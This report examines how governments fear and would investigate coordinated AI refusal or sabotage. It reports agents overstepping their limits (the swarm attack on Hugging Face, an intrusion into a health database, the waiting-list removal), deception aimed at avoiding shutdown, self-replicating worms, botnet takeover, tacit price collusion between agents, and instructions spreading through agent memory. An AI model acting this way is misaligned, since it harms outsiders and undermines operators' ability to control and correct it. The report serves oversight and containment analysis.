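# Coordinated refusal or sabotage by AI systems: what governments fear and how they would investigate and contain it

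## What governments fear and what the words mean

Coordinated refusal or sabotage by AI systems occurs when many systems decline work or damage something, each partly because of what the others do or may do. Governments have reason to treat this as a practical problem, because public bodies, banks and utilities are handing tasks to AI systems that act on their own, and a small number of companies supply the most capable models. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, together attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the autumn, ministers, legislators and security agencies had all spoken publicly about agents that exceed their instructions, though they often meant different things by the same words.

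### The basic terms

A *model* is the very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Software uses it to turn input into text or commands. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Two clerks in different ministries who open the same assistant at the same moment are using two instances with identical weights, and neither instance receives the other's conversation unless something connects them. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, that carries out the many steps of a task on its own. An agent can buy a train ticket, for example, whereas a chatbot only suggests which train to take.

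*Refusal* means that a system declines a request, whatever the cause. Suppose a benefits officer asks an assistant to summarise a file about an assault and gets back one line saying that it cannot help. That line could have come from the model's training, a filter that the supplier placed in front of the model, or a rule that the officer's department wrote, and the officer would see the same words in each case.

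*Sabotage* is action by an AI system that damages the work or systems of those it serves, or of others. An agent that deletes payroll records after being told to free up disk space has committed sabotage in this sense, even if nothing in its run suggests it meant harm. The definition does not require intent because nobody will know the intent when an investigation begins.

*Unsanctioned action* is a broader term that covers anything the operator did not authorise. In August 2026 a man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. According to *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), the agent booked him into classes several weeks further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list to move him up. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agent could not undo the change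 to the waiting list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre used the case as a public reminder about agents.

*Coordination* means that systems adjust their actions to one another, through messages or through expectations about each other. Two people carrying a table through a doorway call out directions, while two people meeting in a narrow corridor may both keep right without speaking because each expects the other to. In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail together without coordinating, because they share a component, a model, an update or a supplier. In 2024 a faulty software update from a cybersecurity firm, which did not involve AI agents, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites the episode as evidence of how much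 depends on a few providers. Someone who saw the outages but didn't know about the update could have mistaken them for a planned attack.

### Four separate fears

Public discussion conflates four fears. The first is mass refusal, in which all of one supplier's systems decline a kind of work that a state depends on, and no other supplier can step in that week. The second is joint sabotage, in which agents working inside an organisation damage its systems together. The third is that agents will act together to attack outsiders who never bought or installed them. The fourth is that officials may mistake any of these for an ordinary fault, or mistake an ordinary fault for joint action by machines and shut down systems that were working.

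Mass refusal, joint sabotage and group attacks call for different preparations. In a mass refusal the state is a customer, and it can protect itself by having a second supplier or staff who can still do the job by hand. Whoever runs the agents and holds their logs has to deal with joint sabotage first. The victim of a group attack has neither the agents' logs nor a contract with their supplier, and may suspect the wrong culprit. Tuquero reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said after the July attack that people in his position think of nation states and hacker groups and "don't think about a company like OpenAI".

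People who use AI to break into systems pose another kind of danger, because a human chooses the target. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that attackers could use powerful models this way within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

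### What the Five Eyes agencies wrote in May 2026

Six agencies from those five countries had already published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. The co-authors include the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The guidance sorts the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability.

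Under behaviour, the agencies describe agents that meet an objective in a way nobody intended, which is usually called specification gaming. For example, an agent told to keep a server running may switch off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also state that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown, and that agents may behave differently under evaluation. They conclude that, until standards and testing methods mature, organisations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They say agents should get only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is stricter than current practice, since the agencies say in their opening paragraph that agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and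 defence.

The agencies come closest to describing joint sabotage under the heading "Rogue agents". They write that one compromised agent can spread false information to others, exploit their trust or operate through hidden channels, and that the result may be "large-scale coordinated misbehaviour that is difficult to attribute and contain". The causes they list, such as stolen credentials, supply-chain tampering and poisoned communications, mostly involve an attacker. They say much less about agents that begin acting together without one, noting only that interactions between agents can evolve towards instability or risky outcomes. This gap mattered two months later, when the agents at OpenAI acted against Hugging Face without an outsider causing them to.

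The guidance is useful on how an incident can be misread. In one scenario, a small flaw in the software that hands out tasks makes agents replan and pass work back and forth until the strain causes parts of the system to fail. Agents then produce invented results, which other agents accept as true, and one of them picks a malicious tool that compromises a neighbouring agent. An investigator who arrives at the end will find both a real fault and a real attack, and could stop after finding either one. The agencies add that degraded performance may itself be a sign of compromise, and that a hijacked agent leaves legitimate-looking logs because it acts under a trusted identity. They also note that identical prompts can lead to different actions, which makes an incident harder to reproduce.

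Mass refusal is not among the five groups of risk. The agencies recommend that agents halt in uncertain situations and pass the matter to a human. This is sound advice for one agent, but if a thousand instances of one model all meet the same unfamiliar input, it could stop a service even though every agent is working as designed.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models on national security grounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon and other parts of the US security establishment. This event best shows how exposed a government is, even though no model refused to work. Such an order would affect any foreign ministry that had built work on those models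 in the same way as a mass refusal, because the work would stop everywhere at once for a reason the ministry could not change.

### Officials after the summer's incidents

British officials moved from general advice to more specific demands over the summer. In May the NCSC told organisations to decide in advance who could stop an agent, and to write response plans that cover "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 4 August its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said frontier models (the most capable ones) had carried out "unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, human-like deceptive behaviour" on the open internet. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* quotes him as saying that detection after the fact would not be enough. The NCSC issued interim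 advice on 20 August, which emphasised sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep an agent away from other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency also wanted agents' actions to be traceable to a particular system or user, and an emergency way to "pull the plug".

The Australian National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact*, which presents research from the Australian AI Safety Institute, advises organisations to agree with one another on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents operate in shared environments. At the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's national healthcare database. Common Dreams reported that he also complained that the company took far too long to tell his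 government.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had meddled with the websites of the US Departments of Education and Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but said that none of the incidents was a breach. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, responded that "rogue agents are now trying to infiltrate our own government systems" and urged Congress to return and pass his bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked for urgent hearings to question company heads and engineers. Common Dreams reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump had signalled that they did not want to regulate. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and he and 14 other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records.

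These statements show that officials fear intrusion by agents nobody sent. They are weaker evidence that officials fear joint action, because Albanese spoke of one agent, and Gottheimer, who spoke of several, may not have meant that they worked together.

The clearest public example of the risk of misreading outages came from the US Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin. On 16 November 2026, after a run of outages at banks, an airline, Microsoft and the aviation regulator, he passed on an unnamed contact's theory that fast, self-repairing AI programs were overwhelming older systems. In the same interview he relayed CISA's view that the outages were unrelated and showed no sign of a cyber attack. "I don't always believe in coincidences until I'm proven wrong," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). Outlook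 India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence for the theory. An official who distrusts coincidences will sooner or later mistake a shared fault, or several unrelated ones, for coordination.

### Amodei's botnet forecast

The starkest forecast of a group attack comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, considers what a more capable swarm of agents might do if it behaved like the one in the Hugging Face attack. He describes a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control that survives attempts to remove it. He wrote that "it is my worry" that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027) such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, with damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns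 of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes the full sentence but omits the hedge from its headline. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) also omits the hedge.

Many specialists find the scenario unlikely. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet's variety protects it, since its millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. John Thickstun of Cornell University says agents would need scarce advanced chips for computing power and, he thinks, human help to get them.

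Anthropic tried to answer the second objection in a research post of 12 October. Its experiments used models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) or fewer, small enough to run on a pool of hijacked household devices. The models could do many of the separate tasks that self-replication requires and copied themselves across a simplified test network, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. The company said small models could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, found "a more than hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University was less dismissive. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut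 down* (2026), she calls the likelihood unknown, neither zero nor guaranteed.

The experiments weaken Thickstun's objection but leave Misra's mostly intact, because a simplified network lacks the variety he relies on. They make a persistent AI worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device, more plausible, though such a worm would fall far short of controlling the entire internet. It may still be the scenario to plan for. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that a larger incident like the July attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet.

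### The dispute over "rogue"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue", which has at least three meanings. The Five Eyes agencies use it mainly for an agent that an attacker has compromised. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions did not spell out, which covers the gym booking. In the botnet debate, the word describes a system that has completely escaped its operator's control.

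Critics object that all three uses draw attention away from the people who built and ran the systems. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Misra told reporters that in the July attack "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do." He said the sandboxes were lax and training had rewarded the agents for communicating. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the attack negligence. On this view, governments should prepare as they would for any dangerous, poorly managed product, by setting enforceable engineering standards and making sure someone can be held liable.

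Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, worries about a later stage. He told Hürriyet Daily News that an agent that bends rules to finish a task could rent or steal computing power elsewhere, and then "they can't unplug you". Amodei's proposals for stronger safeguards, slower development and more cooperation relate to this worry.

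The two sides can agree on every fact of the July attack. An agent can end up outside its operator's control without a hidden agenda; a badly chosen reward and a weak sandbox might be enough. The two sides disagree about whether good engineering will keep pace with more capable models. This matters to governments because it affects whether the emergency shutdown that the NCSC recommends would suffice. The shutdown works while the operator controls the hardware, which covers the failures Misra describes. In the case Aguirre describes, a government would also need to have arranged help from cloud companies, network operators and other states beforehand.

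## How separate AI systems come to act alike

A second supplier or an emergency shutdown protects a government against some joint failures but not others, depending on how the systems came to act alike. A shared cause, such as a bad update, can affect systems that never interact. Agents can also exchange messages and adjust to what they read. They can coordinate tacitly, without messages, if each predicts what similar systems will do and acts on that prediction. Finally, a person can direct them all, or an instruction can spread from one agent to the next.

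### Shared causes

A common-cause failure requires both a failure cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear power plants. In the outages of 2024, the cause was the faulty update and the coupling factor was many organisations' reliance on the same security firm. Neither does much harm alone. A flaw in software that only one ministry uses stays in that ministry, and many offices can share a supplier for years if nothing goes wrong there.

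Separate AI systems can act alike because of the many things they share. Instances of one model have the same weights, and they usually share a cloud service and a set of filters. If a supplier tightened a filter so that it blocked any document mentioning explosives, customs, mine-safety and counter-terrorism offices would all see refusals within the hour, although none of their systems had reacted to any other.

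Removing the coupling factor prevents systems from acting alike in this way. A customs office with a model from a second supplier, behind a different filter, would keep working that Monday. Installing updates in stages also helps, because the other offices can see any problems at the first ones before they update. But a different brand name is weak evidence that two models are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists what rival vendors may still have in common: overlapping public training text, the same base models and the same test suites.

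### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers put a number on this dependence with the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming and describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model divides each component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike every copy at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, strikes each copy independently. If each of two systems fails with probability p, then

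P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both systems fail, and the second is the probability that both fail independently. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the total is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. If the systems were fully independent, it would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so even a β of 0.1 makes joint failure about eleven times as likely.

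More than nine tenths of that risk comes from the first term, so extra copies barely reduce it. Adding a third system with the same β lowers the chance of total failure only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. If the systems failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Halving β to 0.05 is much more effective, lowering the chance of joint failure to about 0.0006 with just two systems.

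β is typically between 1 and 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. Two ministries that use the same AI model through the same cloud service share all three. The basic β-factor model oversimplifies by assuming that a shared cause always affects every component. Later versions give each component some probability of being affected, which suits a bad update that only some offices have installed.

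*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the model to three agents built on different AI models. Each agent read a regulator's web page about a chemical and listed its hazard statements, and a program kept the statements that a majority had reported. On chemicals with two or more statements, the best agent made no mistakes in 70 runs and the worst made 30. The vote protected users from the worst agent but did not clearly beat the best one alone. Raising the shared fraction from 0 to 1 increased the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 0.061 to 0.071. The effect was small largely because this version defines the shared part as a fraction of the best agent's failures, and the best agent hardly ever failed. A vote-counting program that failed 5 per cent of the time had a larger effect, raising the upper estimate to 0.108.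 The experiment covered only nine chemicals, so the exact figures matter less than the effect of the counting program, a shared component that is easy to overlook.

### How often language models fail together

Studies of shared mistakes come closest to measuring β for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, since two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right. In the first dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

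Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the firm Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Random picking sets the baseline for agreement too low, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' answers to estimate how attractive each question's wrong options were. They then counted only the agreement beyond that level, across 38 models and ten benchmarks, and found that some remained.

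They also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. Their measure uses file compression, since two models' responses to open-ended prompts compress well together when the texts share patterns. Excess agreement, where 0 is chance, was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the responses barely helped, as the figures for the most and least similar pairs were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). A procurement office could run the compression test before hiring one supplier as a backup for another, though the relationship is modest (a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for capability and meaning).

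For a government with several AI suppliers, correlations between pairs of models may not show how often all the models will fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 missed the same maths problem in 17 cases out of 330, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2 per cent. (Chen calls this all-wrong rate β, but it is a different quantity from the beta factor.) With only 17 cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A problem with a wrong official answer would look the same in the results as one that defeats every model, and Chen had already had to correct a grading fault that mis-scored wordy responses. The excess over the prediction is plausible, but this preprint from a single author at a company doesn't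 settle it.

In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found that the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.38 on one set of questions and 0.46 on another. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.4 is roughly equivalent to a β of 0.4. In the two-system example, the probability that both systems fail would then be 0.4 × 0.01 + (0.6 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0040, about forty times the probability if they failed independently. This figure is only an illustration, because benchmark questions are deliberately hard and errors in office work may be less alike.

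Similar results come from other kinds of task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.591. By the usual formula, n estimates with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 estimates correlated at 0.591 are equivalent to about 1.65. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest, which conflicts with the company effect that Kim and colleagues found. The task or the choice of models may explain the difference.

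Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among the programs (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30 per cent. Changing the programming language or the style of prompt mattered much less than changing the model. An older experiment by Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in human programmers, whose separately developed versions often failed on the same inputs.

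A second supplier is worth having, but a government that assumes two suppliers are independent will badly underestimate how often both fail. It may also mistake similar behaviour for coordination. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. An applicant rejected by all 20 might suspect a blacklist, but no employer in the simulation knew what the others had done.

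### Messages between agents

Agents can coordinate through messages only if one can write somewhere that another can read, and if what the second agent reads changes what it does. They could use a chat channel, a shared folder, a ticket queue, or a public web page. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face used a message board.

Suppose an agent finds that a server rejects its requests and records this in a shared note. A second agent reads the note, tries another server and records that it works. A third then goes straight to the second server. The three have divided up the search without anyone assigning roles or planning it. In a shared-cause failure, by contrast, all three would have tried the first server and failed.

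Closing the channel breaks this route, if somebody has the power to close it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by who holds that power. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can act alone. Where several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, none of them can control the whole environment. On the open internet, there is no central authority. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. A ministry therefore has far more control when its agents deal only with each other than when they negotiate with suppliers' agents.

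Blocking messages between agents interferes with shared tasks, because the agents have to pass results to each other. An organisation that allows the messages must then monitor them, and Reid and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. There can be more messages than people can check, or the messages can drift into forms that people cannot read.

Errors can spread through messages between AI agents without any coordination. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that an agent early in a chain may pass on a result that is wrong but correctly formatted. If ten copies of the final agent receive that result, they will all make the same error. Cutting the links between the copies would not prevent this, because the error comes from their shared input.

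### Tacit coordination

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal points" for the options people converge on when they cannot talk to each other. If two strangers each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match, random choices succeed once in a hundred tries. People do much better because they pick numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. For this to work, both need a reason to match and some way to predict each other, which can come from an obvious option or a history both have seen.

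Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-answer questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some prompts told the model just to pick an answer, some to guess what another participant would choose, and some to coordinate. The score was based on the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer.

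Models outscored people when prompted only to pick an answer. Their lead shrank when the prompt was to guess or to coordinate, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. This suggests that much of the models' apparent skill comes from their similarity, since a model told only to pick an answer has no reason to try to match anyone. Models from the same family also matched each other more often. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote longer and longer justifications and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help participants match when each sees the list in a different order. Prompting models to choose the most culturally relevant answer did help, raising their scores to people's level or above.

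On this evidence, copies of one model can converge without predicting each other, and swapping in an unrelated model weakens the effect. Markets provide better evidence that agents adjust to one another.

### Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, an agent saw both firms' prices for up to the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also software, and the agents could communicate only through prices.

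The experiment used two prompts, with 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt included a line about not undermining profitability, and total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. The other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, and it led to lower prices than the first. Neither line looks like an instruction to collude, so an inspector who read only the prompts would have found nothing wrong.

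The price records suggest that the two copies of the model were reacting to each other, rather than each setting high prices out of habit. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the response faded over several periods, which is how firms punish a rival for undercutting them. Fish and colleagues then tested whether the text of the agents' plans affects their behaviour. They restarted the simulation about 3,000 times, each time replacing one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agents then set substantially higher prices. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the original runs mentioned a price war, so a search for the phrase would have missed nearly everything the agents wrote. Fish and colleagues report in their 2026 revision that the main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

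*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning, an older and simpler trial-and-error method, also arrived at high prices. Language models reach high prices without the long training that Q-learning needs.

Small changes in how a firm sets up its pricing agent can stop agents from keeping prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested this in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), using a harsher market in which both firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one takes every sale. Most of the conventional learning programs they tested ended up pricing near cost. Language-model agents that saw the raw history of rival prices and set a new price each period could still keep prices high. But when two agents each received a summary of their own profits instead, and revised their pricing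 plans every 25 periods, they drifted towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must cover how a firm deploys its agent as well as the model and the prompt.

Differences between agents can also weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with open-source models in which prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level when the agents were alike. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7 per cent when one had better access to data. Collusion also broke down when competitors were added or when a language model competed with a Q-learning program. It continued when a larger model was combined with a smaller one, because one led and the other followed. Fish and colleagues report that high prices persisted when firms used different pricing agents,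 so how well variety protects against collusion probably depends on how the agents differ.

The conditions that lead pricing agents to collude are very different from those in which AI systems might jointly refuse. Pricing agents see each other's moves every period, have hundreds of rounds to learn from and earn more when both keep prices up. An assistant in one ministry does not normally see what an assistant in another has declined, and its task does not reward it for declining the same things. Tacit refusal across ministries would need some signal that all the systems could see, such as a news report, and each would have to respond partly because it expected the others to. If each simply reacted to the news, the refusals would have a shared cause but would not be tacitly coordinated. Experiments on refusal and on models that protect other models test the possibility of joint refusal more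 directly. Competition law has its own tests for when matching behaviour amounts to an agreement.

### Testing whether a group coordinates

It is hard to tell by eye whether ten or more agents are working together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a statistical test for this and tries it on a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They cannot see each other's guesses, do not know how many agents are playing and are told only "too high" or "too low". If all ten guess 50 and the total of 500 is too high, they may all drop to 25 and end up too low. To settle on the target, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

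The test measures how well the agents' guesses, taken together, predict the group's next error. Riedl then shuffles the data and measures again. One kind of shuffle shifts each agent's guesses in time relative to the others, which keeps each agent's own pattern but destroys any alignment between agents. Any predictive power that remains after this shift therefore does not come from alignment between agents.

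Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. Groups with plain instructions showed little alignment, and giving each agent a personality made the agents more distinct but did not align them. Stable, goal-directed coordination appeared only when the prompt also told each agent to think about what the others might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this as the kind of evidence that should support any claim that a group is more than its parts.

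The study is of limited use to an investigator. On one of the main measures, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, no more than chance would produce. The effect was clear only when Riedl pooled hundreds of groups, and an investigator normally has one incident. The three conditions also had similar success rates, so measurable coordination did not make the groups noticeably better at the game. The study used a single artificial game.

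Still, the ten copies of the same model coordinated only when the prompt included a particular sentence. Having the same weights and a common goal was not enough. Organisations that want their agents to cooperate may well write such sentences themselves. Deleting the sentence is an easy way to break the coordination, provided somebody knows it is there.

### Direction by a person or a spreading instruction

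Agents can act together without knowing about each other if something directs them all. To direct them, a person must get text into the instructions of many agents, the agents must treat that text as a command, and they must have useful permissions. An administrator who edits a prompt that 500 agents load each morning meets all three conditions, and so does a thief with that administrator's password. Most of the causes that the Five Eyes agencies list under "Rogue agents" involve this kind of shared direction.

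From outside, such an attack can look like coordination between machines, because the person in charge can watch the results and change targets. But the remedy is to revoke the password, which would cut the agents off from whoever was directing them. Closing the channels between agents would do nothing. Requiring a second person to approve any change to a shared prompt would make the attack harder to start.

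An instruction can spread among AI agents without anyone directing it after the start. An agent reads a text that contains a command and saves it in its memory or in a shared document, where other agents find it and save it in turn. As with an infection, the spread keeps growing only if each affected agent passes the text on to more than one other on average. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store a text from "activation authority", which is permission for a stored text to influence a later decision. For example, an agent may need to keep a suspicious email as a record, but it has no reason to follow the email's instructions.

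The text need not be malicious. Imagine that an agent handling one late invoice notes that the supplier is trustworthy and needs no second check. The note may be correct for that invoice, but once it becomes a rule in a workflow that every purchasing agent uses, the whole department stops checking that supplier's bills. An auditor looking for an attacker would not find one. The survey describes this as legitimate information that becomes unsafe when its persistence, authority or scope extends beyond the conditions in which it was valid.

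An organisation can block the spread by having its agents treat stored text as information, not orders, and by recording where each entry came from. Cleaning up afterwards is harder, because stopping the agent that first saved the text leaves every later copy in place, including summaries and rules that other agents have derived from it. The survey found little evidence on how to repair those copies, or on whether the problem returns once the agents start learning again.

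## Mass refusal and its possible causes

Many AI systems could decline the same work at once because a filter blocks it, the supplier changes its rules, somebody withdraws the service, every copy of the model learned in training to decline it, or agents influence one another. Only the last of these would make the refusals coordinated. The others are common-cause failures, but officials using the service would at first see only that work had stopped.

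### How each cause would look to an agency

A safety classifier is a filter that scores requests or answers for danger and blocks those with high scores. A stricter filter would stop work in many places at once, but only on the blocked subject. At a public-health laboratory, for example, questions about toxins might fail while payroll queries go through. A copy of the model running on an agency's own servers without the classifier would be unaffected.

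In 2025, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into unwanted refusals while using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude. That version has safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that records risk scores and cannot block anything. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and other firms to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent.

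A usage policy is a contract term about what customers may do with a model, and changing it does not by itself make any model refuse. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy for defence work and could not see how the military used Claude. If a supplier tightened such a policy without also changing the classifier or the model, an agency would receive a notice, but the service would keep answering as usual. The agency's own lawyers would then stop the work.

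When somebody withdraws a service, all requests fail, whatever their subject, and users see failed logins or error messages. This happened to federal employees after 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on a platform it runs for other agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable the service before it knew what work relied on it, and on 2 March it was still telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

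Refusals that come from training are harder to date. The tendency to refuse is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it, including copies on an agency's own servers with no connection to the supplier. The refusals might appear when an agency installs a new version, or years later when it first asks for a certain kind of work. Their wording would vary, and the same request might succeed on a second try. The supplier might not know about the tendency. Testing the model with realistic prompts before deployment helps, but only for the situations the testers included.

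If agents influenced one another, refusals would probably start in one place and spread through the channels that connect the agents. Suppose one agent in a tax office writes in a shared file that returns with foreign income are outside its remit. Other agents read the note and begin handing such returns back to human staff, and the backlog grows over several days. Copies of the same model in another office, which cannot read the file, keep processing those returns. Staff might mistake the refusals for a change in policy, since the agents in the affected office would all give the same reason.

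### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, went to court over the fear that an AI supplier could switch off or alter a model that a government relies on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of the model.

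Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. Trump issued his order to federal agencies the next day, and Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws.

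The department set out its reasons in a memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors (concealed ways into a system). In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

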